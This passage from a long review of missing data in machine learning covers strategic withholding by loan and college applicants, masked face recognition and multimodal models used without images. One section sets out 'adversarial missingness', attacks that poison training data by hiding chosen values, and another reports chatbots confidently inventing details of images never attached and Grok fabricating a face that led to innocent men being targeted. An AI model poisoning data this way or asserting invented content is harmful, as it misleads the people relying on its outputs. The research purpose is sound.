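| Poland | 820 | 64 | 78.3% | 50.3% | 77.3% |
| Taiwan | 13,272 | 23 | 69.7% | 50.1% | 66.7% |

On the Polish and Taiwanese data, the ordinary method did about as well as chance when applicants withheld features. IC-LR prevented this, but it was between 0.4 and 3 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary method when everyone reported in full. MINCUT scored between 50% and 55% on the same data because, with so many features, it could match few new applicants.

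With only four features per dataset, the case for truthful methods was weaker. HILL-CLIMBING was the most consistent of the three, but on the Polish data it scored 65.9%, about the same as the ordinary method when applicants withheld features (66.0%) and 5.5 points below that method when everyone reported in full (71.4%). Withholding did little harm to the ordinary method on the Australian data, where that method still scored 79.1%. Krishnaswamy and colleagues explain that the filled-in values happened to count against applicants in these two datasets, so hiding a feature rarely helped them. This explanation fits the Australian data better than the Polish data, where withholding still lowered the ordinary method's score by 5.4 points.

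Using a separate model for each pattern of missing features worked well in the hospital studies but very badly here. On the Australian data with four features, this approach had the highest accuracy of any method, 80.8%, when applicants reported everything, but its accuracy fell to 54.5% when they withheld features. An applicant with all four features can choose among as many as 16 models by leaving out different features, and needs approval from only one. HILL-CLIMBING gives applicants a similar choice, but its training takes that choice into account.

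All of these applicants were simulated. They knew the classifier perfectly, and the unintentional gaps in their data were random, whereas real gaps in credit histories are more common in some groups than in others.

### Silence as bad news

With the reversed scale, IC-LR treats a hidden payment record like the worst possible one. Forty years earlier, economists had argued that a rational buyer would treat anything a seller withholds the same way. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) gives the example of a seller of boxes that can hold up to 100 apples, who may stay silent but may not lie. If the seller labels a box as holding at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. If there is no label, they should expect an empty box. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News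 and Bad News*, likewise concludes that buyers expect any information a salesperson withholds to be unfavourable.

Suppose test scores run from 1 to 5, all equally common, and a college assumes that applicants who withhold their scores have the average score of that group. If everyone withholds, the average is 3, so applicants with a 4 or a 5 report their scores. The average for the rest falls to 2, so those with a 3 report. It then falls to 1.5, so those with a 2 report. Only applicants with a 1 still withhold, and the college can infer their score. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

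Unravelling stops early if some people have nothing to report. Suppose that half of all applicants never took the test, and that they would also have averaged 3. Applicants with a 1 or a 2 can withhold their scores and pass as non-takers. The applicants who report no score then average 2.57, so those with a 3 still report. The low scorers gain at the expense of those who never took the test, whom the college values at 2.57 instead of 3.

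### What applicants do when tests are optional

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many American colleges went *test-optional*, letting applicants decide whether to send their scores and promising not to penalise those who didn't. The share of applicants who reported an SAT score fell from 73% to 40% in a single year, according to figures cited in *Voluntary Report of Standardized Test Scores* (Chen and Jin, 2025). If unravelling were complete, nearly everyone with a score would have reported it.

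*Strategic Disclosure of Test Scores* (McManus, Howell and Hurwitz, 2023) links SAT scores, including those that applicants withheld, to 503,247 applications to 50 colleges for entry in autumn 2021. Two of the three researchers work for the College Board, which runs the SAT. Every applicant in the sample had an SAT score, but only 44% of the applications included it. Applicants mostly sent high scores and withheld low ones. Those who sent their score to only some colleges tended to choose the ones where it was relatively high.

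Applicants with low scores seem to have benefited from withholding them. At 56% of the colleges, applicants with scores in the bottom quarter of the college's pool were at least three percentage points more likely to get in if they withheld them. At 58% of the colleges, applicants in the top quarter were at least three points more likely to get in if they reported their scores. These comparisons do not adjust for grades or anything else in the application, so they are only rough evidence of what an individual gained. They do suggest that many colleges kept their promise and did not treat a missing score as the worst possible score.

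Some applicants doubted the promise, however. Applicants with low scores were more likely to withhold them if they lived where the pandemic had cut testing the most. Disclosure theory predicts this, because a missing score is less likely to be taken as a sign of a low one where few people could take the test. The withheld scores also contained useful information, since students who withheld them earned lower grades in their first year of college than students who reported theirs.

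A college can also estimate a missing score from the rest of the application, which is called conditional imputation. Applicants who choose what to report then have a reason to hide any score below the estimate, and the estimate is highest for those with good grades. McManus and colleagues found this pattern too. Among applicants with the same SAT score, those whose grades predicted a lower score were more likely to report it.

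Chen and Jin tested the same incentive in a laboratory. In each of 50 rounds, participants received a private score and a public score between 1 and 5 and decided whether to report the private one. The two scores tended to be similar. A computer playing the college admitted the half of the applicants with the highest estimated totals. When it assigned low estimates to unreported scores, 21.7% of participants with the lowest private score reported it, compared with 93.5% of those with the highest. Among participants with a private score of 3, 89.6% of those with the lowest public score reported their private score, but only 21.4% of those with the highest did.

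Applicants can also misjudge their own interests. Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine (2025), in *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants*, found that high-achieving applicants from less advantaged backgrounds withheld test scores that would have helped them. Their chance of admission was 2.9% without a score and 10.2% with one. Elite colleges consider an applicant's background when they judge scores, so a score that looks mediocre beside a college's published average may still be impressive. A truthful classifier would protect applicants from this mistake if they believed it was truthful.

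Dessein, Frankel and Kartik (2025) suggest in *Test-Optional Admissions* that social pressure explains why a college would want to see less information about its applicants. In their model, a college is worse off when the public dislikes its decisions, and it can reduce this harm by not seeing some of the test scores.

### Applicants who have nothing to report

Truthful classifiers give applicants no reason to hide data, but they also disadvantage people who never had the data. Krishnaswamy and colleagues compare these people to immigrants who cannot get a credit card because they have no credit history. They argue that some of this disadvantage is inevitable, because if one person could be admitted with a blank application, everyone could be admitted by submitting one.

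How much of the added error is inevitable depends on whether the college can check why a score is missing. In the two-test example, if the testing agencies confirmed who had taken which test, the college could accept applicants who took only the ACT and scored high, and reject those hiding a low SAT score. Its error would return to 25%. Such checks reduce applicants' privacy, and so do truthful classifiers. Someone who leaves out a sensitive feature for personal reasons is treated the same as someone hiding bad news.

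Taking an applicant's best result also favours people who can afford more attempts. Shah (2026), in *College Admissions Testing and Learning about Ability*, studied North Carolina, where students must take the ACT. Students from low-income families were less likely to also take the SAT, and those who took it improved less on their ACT result. They therefore ranked lower by best score than by first ACT score. An ensemble that accepts any applicant accepted by at least one of its members could have the same effect, even though it gives nobody a reason to hide a score.

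The evidence on whether optional tests help disadvantaged students is mixed. Avery, Shi and Magouirk (2025), in *Test-Optional College Admissions*, found that elite colleges enrolled more students with high grades and lower scores, especially students from lower-income families and those whose parents had not been to college. But underrepresented students did not apply to these colleges at higher rates. In Chen and Jin's simulations, requiring the test produced a better-prepared and more diverse class than 11 of the 16 test-optional policies did. A few of the others produced a more diverse but less prepared class, but this depended on applicants misjudging how the college would treat a withheld score. The simulations assume that every applicant has a score. By early 2025, several universities, including MIT, Dartmouth and Yale, had gone back to requiring tests, while most colleges remained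 test-optional.

### Omission in the training data

The three truthful methods all assume that past applicants reported everything they had. A college that has been test-optional for years has no such records, and a company that buys its data depends on what the supplier chooses to include. In *adversarial missingness*, someone hides selected values in the training data so that a model learns something false.

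In a hypothetical example, a lender has records of 100 people with high incomes, 80 of whom repaid their loans, and 100 people with low incomes, 60 of whom repaid. The data supplier deletes the incomes of 25 low-income people who did not repay. If the lender discards incomplete records, 60 of the remaining 75 low-income borrowers repaid, which is 80%, the same rate as for high-income borrowers. Income now seems unrelated to repayment, although every value the lender sees is true.

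*Deception by Omission* (Koyuncu, Yener and colleagues, 2023) introduced this kind of attack for models that learn which variables cause which. It considers data that an attacker can withhold but not forge, for instance because each sensor digitally signs its readings. The attacker chooses which values to hide so that the visible ones look like a sample from a world in which a particular causal link does not exist. The attack misled popular algorithms on both real and artificial data. It relies on the modeller assuming that whether a value is missing depends only on observed values.

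A later paper, *Exploiting the Data Gap* by Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues (2024), extends the attack to ordinary regression. It covers modellers who discard incomplete records, fill gaps with averages, or predict missing values from the other features. In a two-feature example, hiding the first feature in 8.4% of cases made its weight statistically indistinguishable from zero. Accuracy fell only from 83.6% to 83.1%, so a routine accuracy check would probably have missed the attack. On real datasets, including one of Californian house prices, hiding less than 20% of the data made significant features look insignificant.

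The attacker in these experiments has the complete data and knows how the modeller handles missing values, which is plausible for a data supplier but not for a single loan applicant. Koyuncu and colleagues also tested defences that estimate each training case's contribution to the model and look for harmful cases. These defences did not stop the attacks, but they were designed to detect false records added to the data, and the attacks did not add any.

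## Face recognition when a mask covers the face

A face mask removes part of the input to a face recognition system, whether the wearer wants to avoid infection or identification. Whether the missing input helps or harms the wearer depends mainly on the system's purpose.

Phones and passport gates use *one-to-one matching*, which compares a new photo with a stored photo of the person the user claims to be. A neural network turns each photo into a list of numbers, called a *template*, so that photos of the same person give similar lists. A common measure of the similarity of two templates a and b is the cosine of the angle between them,

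s = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The system accepts the user if s exceeds a threshold.

A *false non-match* occurs when the system judges two photos of the same person to show different people, and a *false match* occurs when it judges photos of two different people to show the same person. The system can also *fail to process* an image because it finds no face or cannot extract usable features. Raising the similarity score required for a match prevents some false matches but causes more false non-matches. Testers therefore often fix the false-match rate, for example at 1 in 100,000, and compare false non-match rates.

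Suppose a passport gate's match threshold is 0.30, and a traveller's bare face scores 0.55 against the passport photo. If a mask lowers the score to 0.25, the gate stays shut. The camera still records pixels in the covered area, but they show cloth. The covered features are therefore corrupted, and the system can treat them as missing only if it detects the mask.

### The NIST tests of 2020

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests face recognition algorithms. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) measured how masks affected 89 algorithms that developers had submitted before the pandemic. The algorithms compared 5.2 million webcam pictures of travellers entering the United States with good-quality stored photos of about a million applicants for immigration benefits. To simulate a mask, software located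 68 points on each traveller's face and drew a solid shape over the lower part. The stored photos stayed unmasked, as when a gate compares a masked traveller with an old passport photo.

At a false-match rate of 1 in 100,000, the best algorithms wrongly rejected about 0.3% of bare faces. With the largest mask, which covered about 70% of the face, this rose to about 5%. Many algorithms that rejected fewer than 1% of bare faces rejected between 20% and 50% of masked ones.

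An algorithm's accuracy on bare faces was a poor guide to its accuracy on masked ones. *Evaluation of Face Recognition Accuracy for Subjects Potentially Wearing Face Masks*, a talk by Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), showed two algorithms tested with the same kind of mask. The false non-match rate rose from 0.4% to 2.4% for one and from 1% to 43% for the other. The second may have relied more on the lower face, much as the lopsided spam filter relied on one word. NIST treats the algorithms as black boxes, so its tests cannot confirm this.

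People rejected at a gate can usually try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of failing, only 0.25% of people would fail twice in a row. But Ngan and colleagues warn that a second attempt may not help if an algorithm consistently fails on masked faces.

### Nose, shape and colour

Four months later, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) added 65 algorithms that developers had submitted after mid-March 2020. The table gives the rise in the median algorithm's false non-match rate compared with bare faces.

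| Top edge of the mask | Algorithms from before the pandemic | Later algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Below the nose | 10 times | 6 times |
| Typical height on the nose | 25 times | 20 times |
| Near the eyes | 36 times | 30 times |

NIST included the lowest mask position because travellers at a gate could be asked to pull their masks below the nose for the photo. For the median algorithm, that would cut false rejections by more than half compared with a mask at the typical height.

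Santos, Santiago and Marques (2026), in *Face Inpainting with Identity Preserving Latent Diffusion Models*, covered only the eyes, nose or mouth with a rectangle and compared each photo's template with that of the uncovered original. Covering the nose reduced the similarity more than covering the mouth, which helps explain why the nose matters. Covering the eyes reduced it most, so dark glasses might make recognition much less accurate, but NIST did not test them.

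Masks that stretched across the cheeks caused about twice as many false non-matches as round ones in the older algorithms, and about 1.5 times as many in the newer ones. Many algorithms also made more errors with black and red masks than with light blue and white ones, but NIST did not investigate why. A solid mask hides the same pixels whatever its colour, so colour would not affect a system that found the face and ignored the covered area. Some algorithms were therefore probably processing the cloth as though it were skin, or failing to find the face at all. Ngan and colleagues found that colour affected how often some algorithms failed to produce a template.

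### Training on masked faces

The median false non-match rate on masked faces was about 25% lower for the later algorithms than for the earlier ones. Some developers improved much more than that, including one that cut its rate from 43% to 5% by July 2020. The best of the later algorithms wrongly rejected between 2.4% and 5% of masked faces, about the same as the best algorithms' rate on unmasked faces in mid-2017. But some algorithms that were accurate on unmasked faces still wrongly rejected between 10% and 40% of masked ones.

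NIST did not know which developers had adapted their algorithms to masks, or how. In *Masked Face Recognition under Different Backbones*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence that training can recover some of the lost accuracy. They trained networks on a large public collection of faces, with masks on 15% of the images. The masks hide the same block of features that the network will lose in use, unlike the random deletion used to train spam filters. They tested the networks on 100,000 pairs of faces, at a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000.

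| Network | Accuracy, bare faces | Accuracy, masked faces |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, older version | 96.93% | 65.12% |
| Smaller, retrained without masks | 98.30% | 72.57% |
| Smaller, retrained with masks | 98.22% | 85.00% |
| Larger, older version | 99.11% | 80.93% |
| Larger, retrained with masks | 99.06% | 90.07% |

Training with masks barely reduced accuracy on bare faces. It accounted for only part of the improvement, because retraining the smaller network without masks had already added more than seven points. Even the larger network failed on about a tenth of masked pairs, compared with a hundredth of bare ones. The training and test images came from the same collection, so these results don't show how well the networks would handle sunglasses or unfamiliar masks.

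The best algorithms have improved much further since 2020. Neurotechnology, a company that competes in the NIST tests, lists the results as of 20 December 2023 on its page *FRTE Face Masks Effects*. Among 263 submissions, the lowest false non-match rate was 0.60% with masks and 0.13% without. The permitted false-match rate was 1 in a million, a tenth of the rate in the 2020 reports. Masks still made the lowest error rate more than four times as high, but the best masked rate was close to the best rate for bare faces in 2020.

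### A closed gate and a missed suspect

At a gate, a false non-match shuts out the rightful user. If 10,000 masked travellers pass through each day, a rise in the false non-match rate from 0.3% to 5% increases false rejections from 30 to 500 a day, and staff must check those people by hand. In most cases, a mask on the new photo slightly reduces false matches, so masks do not help impostors. Travellers also want the system to recognise them, so most will lower a mask when asked.

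A watchlist camera compares each passer-by with stored photos of wanted people. A wanted person can cause a false non-match, and so pass undetected, by covering their face. They can choose a wide black mask that reaches almost to the eyes, so the error rate for a typical mask understates the risk. An algorithm that wrongly rejects 43% of masked travellers at a gate might miss a similar share of masked suspects.

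The 2020 reports tested only one-to-one matching, but Zhang and colleagues also searched for faces in larger collections. Their larger network, trained with masks, ranked the right person first in 98.15% of searches among 10,000 bare faces and 96.05% among 100,000. When the face was masked, these figures fell to 89.60% and 80.22%. The mask reduced accuracy more in the larger collection, where more people look alike around the eyes.

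An operator could catch more masked suspects by lowering the threshold, but this would also cause more false alarms. With 1,000 people on the watchlist and a false-match rate of 1 in 100,000 per comparison, about one innocent passer-by in 100 sets off an alarm. If the lower threshold makes false matches ten times as common, that rises to about one in ten. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to face recognition errors by March 2026. The count is not limited to masked suspects.

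### When both photos show a mask

An airport might photograph a masked passenger at check-in and compare that photo with another taken at boarding, when the passenger is still masked. Ngan and colleagues found that when both photos showed masks, most algorithms made 10 to 100 times as many false matches as when only the new photo did. At the same threshold, a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 would rise to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Many algorithms also made fewer false non-matches. Both changes would follow if the software treated the mask as part of the face, because any two photos showing similar masks would then look more alike.

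NIST's *Face Recognition Software Shows Improvement in Recognizing Masked Faces* points out that a stranger is far more likely to unlock a phone if its owner was masked in the saved image. This is the opposite of the effect masks have on security at a gate.

Algorithms from two developers, Idemia and Pensees, kept the false-match rate roughly constant for every combination of masked and bare faces. Ngan and colleagues outline one way a system might do this. It would check each photo for a mask, make one template from the whole face and another from the area around the eyes, and compare only the eye areas if either photo showed a mask. *MGFace* (2026) also uses mask detection, adding a mask classifier to an existing recognition network and using the classifier's output to guide how the system compares faces.

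Using a separate comparison for masked faces resembles using a separate model for each pattern of missing features, which worked badly when loan applicants could choose the pattern. An impostor can also choose the comparison, by putting on a mask. The eye-area comparison therefore needs its own threshold, strict enough to keep false matches rare. If each comparison has a false-match rate of 1 in 100,000, an impostor who tries both has at most a 2 in 100,000 chance of getting in.

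### Real masks and real cameras

NIST drew its masks on existing photos, so they could not affect how the camera took the picture. The US Department of Homeland Security tested real masks in 2020. According to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *DHS finds facial recognition tech in COVID-19 mask wearers up to 96%*, the test combined six image-capture systems with ten matching algorithms and involved 582 volunteers. Without masks, the median combination identified about 93% of people, and the best identified nearly everyone. With masks, the median fell to 77%, the best combination identified 96% and the worst identified 4%, as VentureBeat's *The U.S. Department of Homeland Security tested technology* reported.

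Much of the loss happened before matching. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition up to 96 percent accurate with masks* reports that the camera failed to capture an image in 6% of attempts with bare faces and 14% with masks. Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally 2021 results show accuracy gains* reports that three quarters of the errors in a 2021 follow-up test, which focused on masks, arose during photo capture. Training the matching network on masked faces cannot correct these capture failures.

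AFCEA's *DHS Testing Shows Masks Complicate Racial Picture on Facial Recognition* (2021) reports that masks also widened racial gaps, even in the better systems. Without masks, 32 of the 60 combinations in the 2020 test met a 95% success standard for white volunteers, but only 22 did for Black volunteers. One possible cause is the contrast between a bright white mask and darker skin, which the test facility's technical director describes in Biometric Update's *DHS finds masks cause jump in face biometrics errors for some races*. NIST's 2020 reports did not break down their results for masked faces by demographic group.

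### Reconstructing the covered part

Image generators can replace a mask with a convincing nose and mouth. This is a form of imputation, and it cannot recover what made the hidden part of the face unique. Let I be the person's identity, V the visible part of the photo, and R a reconstruction that the generator makes from V and random noise. Then

P(I | V, R) = P(I | V).

A reconstruction of the masked part of a face adds no evidence about who the person is beyond what the visible part provides. Two people who look the same above the mask would get the same range of invented faces, however different their real mouths and chins were, so any similarity between an invented chin and a suspect's real one is not evidence. A reconstruction might still help a matching algorithm that handles masked faces poorly, but only by making better use of the visible part.

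Santos and colleagues note that standard generators tend to drift towards an average face, so the result may look convincing but lose the person's identity. In *When Diffusion Models Forget Who You Are*, Ding, Xie and colleagues (2026) show that a reconstructed face can score relatively well for realism but poorly for identity. They hid the lower face, the eyes, the whole face or random areas, filled the gaps and used a recognition network to compare the results with the true faces. A generic generator scored 0.326 for identity similarity, while their own method, which also received five other photos of the same person, scored 0.766. Yet on a standard measure of realism, the generic generator beat four of the eight methods that used extra photos.

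The improvement in identity thus came from the extra photos, which an investigator has only after choosing a suspect. If those photos showed the wrong person, the reconstruction would probably look like that person and could seem to confirm the mistake.

Activists have nevertheless used reconstructions to try to identify unknown people. Ng's *AI is unmasking ICE officers. Can Washington do anything about it?* describes a group that generates faces for masked officers of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, from videos of arrests. Volunteers then search for similar faces online with tools such as PimEyes. The organiser, Dominick Skinner, said the method needs at least 35% of the face to be visible, and estimated that about 60% of results lead to the wrong person. He said volunteers check the matches in another way before publishing names. Even a search with a genuine photo is likely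 to return some wrong matches. At a false-match rate of 1 in 100,000, a search of 10 million faces would return about 100 strangers.

In January 2026, a masked ICE agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Users of X asked its chatbot, Grok, to remove the agent's mask, and the face it invented spread online with the name "Steve Grove". NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reports that at least two men with that name, neither connected to the shooting, became targets of public anger. News organisations identified the agent as someone else.

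Tuquero (2026), in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, traced the images to a single bystander's video in which the agent's face stayed covered. Some of the images showed the agent smiling. One of the two men, who owned a gun shop in Missouri, resembled the AI-generated face. He had never been to Minnesota, but Meta removed his personal Facebook account and rejected his appeal.

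## Text-and-image models used without the image

A system that works with both text and images can lose the whole image, whereas a mask hides only part of it. An upload may fail, a user may attach nothing, or a privacy rule may block the file. A kind of input, such as text, images or sound, is called a *modality*. When a modality is missing, all of its features are missing at once.

A filter for hateful memes needs both the caption and the picture, because harmless words can become an insult beside certain photos. When the picture is missing, the filter usually does worse than a model trained only on captions.

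### How models combine text and images

An *encoder* is a neural network that turns an input into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Let t be the vector for the text and v the vector for the image. There are several common ways to combine them:

- **Joined vectors:** The model places t and v end to end and passes the longer list to a classifier. In the simplest case, the score is w_t·t + w_v·v.
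- **Gates:** A small network uses both vectors to compute a number g between 0 and 1 for each position. A common rule for the combined value is g·t + (1 − g)·v, so the image affects how much of the text gets through.
- **Cross-attention:** The image has a separate vector for each region. For each piece of text, the network gives the regions weights that add up to 1 and takes their weighted average. It can do the same in the other direction.
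- **Paired encoders:** Developers first train two encoders together so that matching texts and images get similar vectors, as in the model CLIP. A classifier then uses the average of the two vectors, or both joined together.

*Vision-language models* turn the image into vectors that a language model processes along with the words.

When the image is missing, the software usually replaces it with zeros or another fixed placeholder. If the model joins the text and image vectors, zeros remove the image's part of the score, but the text's weights were learned for use alongside an image. If the model uses cross-attention, the attention weights over the placeholder still add up to 1, so the model combines the text with the placeholder at the same total weight it would give a real image.

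### Worse than a model that never had images

Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, trained nine kinds of model on each of three datasets, for a total of 27 settings. One dataset contains memes, another pairs chest X-rays with reports, and the third, SNLI-VE, tests whether a model can tell if a sentence fits a picture or contradicts it. In each setting, they also trained a text-only model with the same architecture, replacing every image with a placeholder. They measured performance by F1 score, which has a maximum of 100 and combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of true cases the model finds.

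The table gives some of the results on SNLI-VE.

| Model | Text and image | Text-only model | Image removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined vectors | 86.22 | 81.84 | 73.04 |
| Gate | 86.53 | 82.31 | 71.70 |
| Cross-attention | 86.64 | 81.85 | 66.35 |
| Paired encoders, averaged | 76.62 | 76.52 | 74.15 |
| BLIP-2, a vision-language model | 81.72 | 77.51 | 70.64 |

In all 27 settings, the text-and-image model did worse than the text-only model when used without images. When given both inputs, it did best in 26 settings and tied with the text-only model in the other.

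Removing the image lowered scores by 4.74 points on average, with a range from 0.08 to 20.29. The text-only models scored 1.43 points below the models with complete inputs. The other 3.31 points, about 70% of the loss, therefore came from using a model trained with images, not from losing the image's information. In Zhou and colleagues' example of two offsetting features, losing one likewise made the model perform worse than if it had used neither.

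The losses averaged 9.1 points on SNLI-VE, 3.1 on the X-rays and 2.0 on the memes. The meme models may have lost little because their scores were already low. They scored between 66.9 and 69.5 with complete inputs, and a model that calls every meme hateful would score 66.7 if half of the memes are hateful.

The cross-attention model also did worse than a single-modality model when Sui and colleagues removed the text instead. On SNLI-VE, the image-only model scored 68.74 with no variation across three runs, so it was probably giving the same answer every time. The cross-attention model scored 66.35 without the image, so it would have done better by always answering "yes".

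They also tested multiple-choice questions about pictures. The model that used images was 50.8% accurate with the right image, 38.9% with no image and 39.9% when the images were shuffled so that questions came with the wrong pictures. A text-only model was 47.2% accurate. Removing the image therefore lowered accuracy about as much as supplying a wrong one.

### Rotated directions

Sui and colleagues trace the damage to changes inside the network. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, which can be written as

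W = UΣVᵀ.

The columns of V are directions in the input, and Σ gives the strength of each direction's effect on the output. Sui and colleagues took the strongest directions in the model trained on text and images and measured their average angle to the strongest directions in the text-only model.

Suppose a layer in the text-only model responds to a single direction, (1, 0), and training with images turns this direction by 16°, to about (0.96, 0.28). The layer then picks up 96% of the original signal, plus 28% of any signal in the perpendicular direction, (0, 1). The added signal may be useful when there is an image, but when a placeholder replaces the image, it can shift the model toward a wrong answer. On SNLI-VE, the average angle was about 16° in one of the cross-attention layers and only 2° in the final layer.

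Across the 27 settings, larger rotations went with larger losses, with a correlation of 0.91 after Sui and colleagues put the model families on a common scale. This does not prove that the rotation causes the loss, because longer training could both turn the directions further and make the model rely more on images. SNLI-VE has about 353,000 training examples, compared with about 2,900 for the X-rays, and adjusting for model family does not remove differences between datasets. The correlation also uses the whole loss from removing the image, including the part that a text-only model would also have.

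### Repairing a single layer

Changing the rotation and measuring the result is a better test. The repair method, *geodesic unlearning*, works as follows:

1. Train a text-only model with the same architecture.
2. Use held-out data to choose one layer. The choice favours layers with a large rotation, and layers where the cases that the model gets wrong without the image already lean clearly towards the wrong answer.
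3. Turn that layer's eight strongest input directions three quarters of the way towards those of the text-only model.
4. Leave the rest of the network unchanged.

The repair raised the cross-attention model's score without the image from 57.63 to 60.88 on the memes, from 80.00 to 81.41 on the X-rays and from 66.35 to 74.41 on SNLI-VE, where it closed about half of the gap to the text-only model. It lowered scores on complete inputs by 1.27 points on the memes and by about 0.1 on the other two datasets. The repair raised BLIP-2's score without the image by only 0.01 points. Sui and colleagues suggest that the harmful dependence is spread over more layers in models like BLIP-2.

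These results support the rotation account for the cross-attention model, but one comparison is puzzling. When Sui and colleagues moved the directions along a straight line instead of a curved path, the score on SNLI-VE was only 66.84. By their formula, a 16° rotation taken three quarters of the way ends at about 12° on either path. Even for a 90° rotation, the endpoints differ by only about 4°, which is unlikely to explain a gap of 7.6 points.

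### Dropout, reconstruction or a second model

*Modality dropout* prepares the model during training. At each step, with probability p, the computer replaces the whole image with a placeholder but keeps the correct answer, and adjusts the weights as usual. On average, training then minimises

(1 − p)·L(text, image) + p·L(text, placeholder),

where L is the ordinary loss. Deleting individual image features at random is no substitute, because independent deletions almost never remove the whole image at once.

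Sui and colleagues tested a method similar to modality dropout that calculates the loss with and without the image for every example and gives the loss without the image half as much weight. This is equivalent to p = 1/3. The table compares it with other remedies on SNLI-VE. Each cell gives the score without the image, then the score on complete inputs.

| Remedy | Cross-attention | Paired encoders, averaged | BLIP-2 |
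|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.35 / 86.64 | 74.15 / 76.62 | 70.64 / 81.72 |
| Single-layer repair | 74.41 / 86.53 | 75.58 / 75.65 | 70.65 / 81.73 |
| Training with and without the image | 79.92 / 85.70 | 76.31 / 75.22 | 75.05 / 81.19 |
| Switching to the text-only model | 81.85 / 86.64 | 76.52 / 76.62 | 77.51 / 81.72 |

Training the model both with and without the image recovered much more performance than the repair did, but lowered scores on complete inputs by 0.5 to 1.4 points. Switching to a text-only model when the image is missing worked best and did not affect scores on complete inputs, because it leaves the original model unchanged. The repair also requires developers to train this text-only model, so its main advantage over switching is that they do not have to run two models afterwards.

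Switching works only if the software can tell that the image is missing. It also needs more models as the number of modalities grows. Covering every combination of text, sound and video takes seven. Users who stand to benefit from the decision can also choose which model is used. A claimant could leave out a photo that would weaken an insurance claim and have the text-only model assess the claim, much as loan applicants could choose among models by withholding features.

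*Reconstruction* estimates the missing image's vector from the text and passes it to the original model. The estimate contains no new information about the real image, so it can help only by giving the model an input closer to those it was trained on. In Sui and colleagues' tests, the reconstruction method SMIL raised the cross-attention model's score on SNLI-VE from 66.35 to 72.20, but lowered it by about a point on the memes and the X-rays. If the system reconstructs only missing inputs and leaves the original model unchanged, results on complete inputs need not get worse, but the extra network takes more computing power.

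### Fixed and random absence

Removing the same modality from every test case can give very different results from removing modalities at random. In *MissMAC-Bench*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared 27 methods for recognising sentiment or emotion in video clips from the words, the sound and the picture. They trained each method once and used the same weights in every test. They also barred methods from training on the pattern of gaps used in the test, though two methods needed an exception. Many earlier studies had matched the gaps in training to those in the test, as Globerson and Roweis did when they tuned their spam and digit classifiers.

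The table gives F1 scores for one method of each type on CMU-MOSI, a dataset of video film reviews. In the random test, two thirds of the inputs were missing, so each clip kept only one modality.

| Method | All inputs | Words only | Sound and picture only | Random absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMT, trained with random masking | 84.8 | 85.2 | 42.3 | 61.9 |
| MissModal, which aligns complete and incomplete inputs | 86.0 | 84.4 | 25.1 | 52.8 |
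| MMIN, which reconstructs missing inputs | 85.0 | 85.0 | 52.3 | 59.0 |
| LNLN, which adapts to missing inputs | 84.3 | 83.5 | 48.7 | 62.7 |

Removing the words severely reduced performance here, while losing the sound and picture hardly mattered. Other methods in the benchmark also scored 42.3 and 25.1. A model would get exactly these scores by answering "positive" or "negative" every time if the clips were split 58 to 42, so these methods had probably stopped distinguishing between clips.

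The random test obscures this difference. If each modality was equally likely to survive, about a third of the clips kept their words, so a score around 60 roughly averages good predictions for those clips and near-guesses for the rest. An attacker would remove the words from every clip.

A larger language model made the imbalance worse. ALMT's score rose to 89.3 on complete inputs but fell to 35.3 without the words. Sound and picture can still matter a great deal. On a dataset of acted conversations, the same version's accuracy at recognising emotions fell from 67.7% to 48.8% when it had only the words.

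Lin and colleagues conclude that reconstruction and adaptation work best when inputs are randomly missing, and that adaptation gives the best balance between complete and incomplete inputs. They report that random masking during training mostly lowered scores on complete inputs compared with the originally published results. But they also changed how the methods process sound and images, so masking may not account for the whole difference.

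### Answers about images that are not there

Unlike a classifier, which has to give an answer, a chatbot can point out that it has received no image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) put 200 questions about pictures to leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, without attaching any pictures. On average, the models described the absent picture more than 60% of the time without expressing any doubt. Adding a common instruction to base answers on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

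The models invented specific details. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. In another test, Asadi and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro that one medical image was attached and asked for a diagnosis. In 200 attempts for each of five kinds of image, it named diseases more often than it reported nothing wrong or gave no diagnosis. Its common answers included heart attack and melanoma.

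The models' replies mentioned the missing image more often in chat apps than through developer interfaces. But stating that there was one attachment brought the rate of invented descriptions in the apps back up. A failed upload could have the same effect if the software still lists an attachment. Someone could also exploit this by attaching a blank file to an expense claim in the hope that the model will describe a suitable receipt.

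High scores on image tests do not rule out the problem, because the questions often give away the answers. On a microscopy test with five options per question, GPT-5.1 answered 61.5% of questions correctly with the images and 43.8% without them, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions, and it outperformed the leading models and radiologists on new questions from the same benchmark.

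More recent open models can also answer some visual questions without the image. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that Gemma4-31B answered every question correctly without images on a multiple-choice volume test with a fixed layout. On other tasks, removing the images lowered models' scores by up to 60 percentage points. A small drop does not always mean that a model is ignoring the images, since all three models scored zero on one task with or without them.

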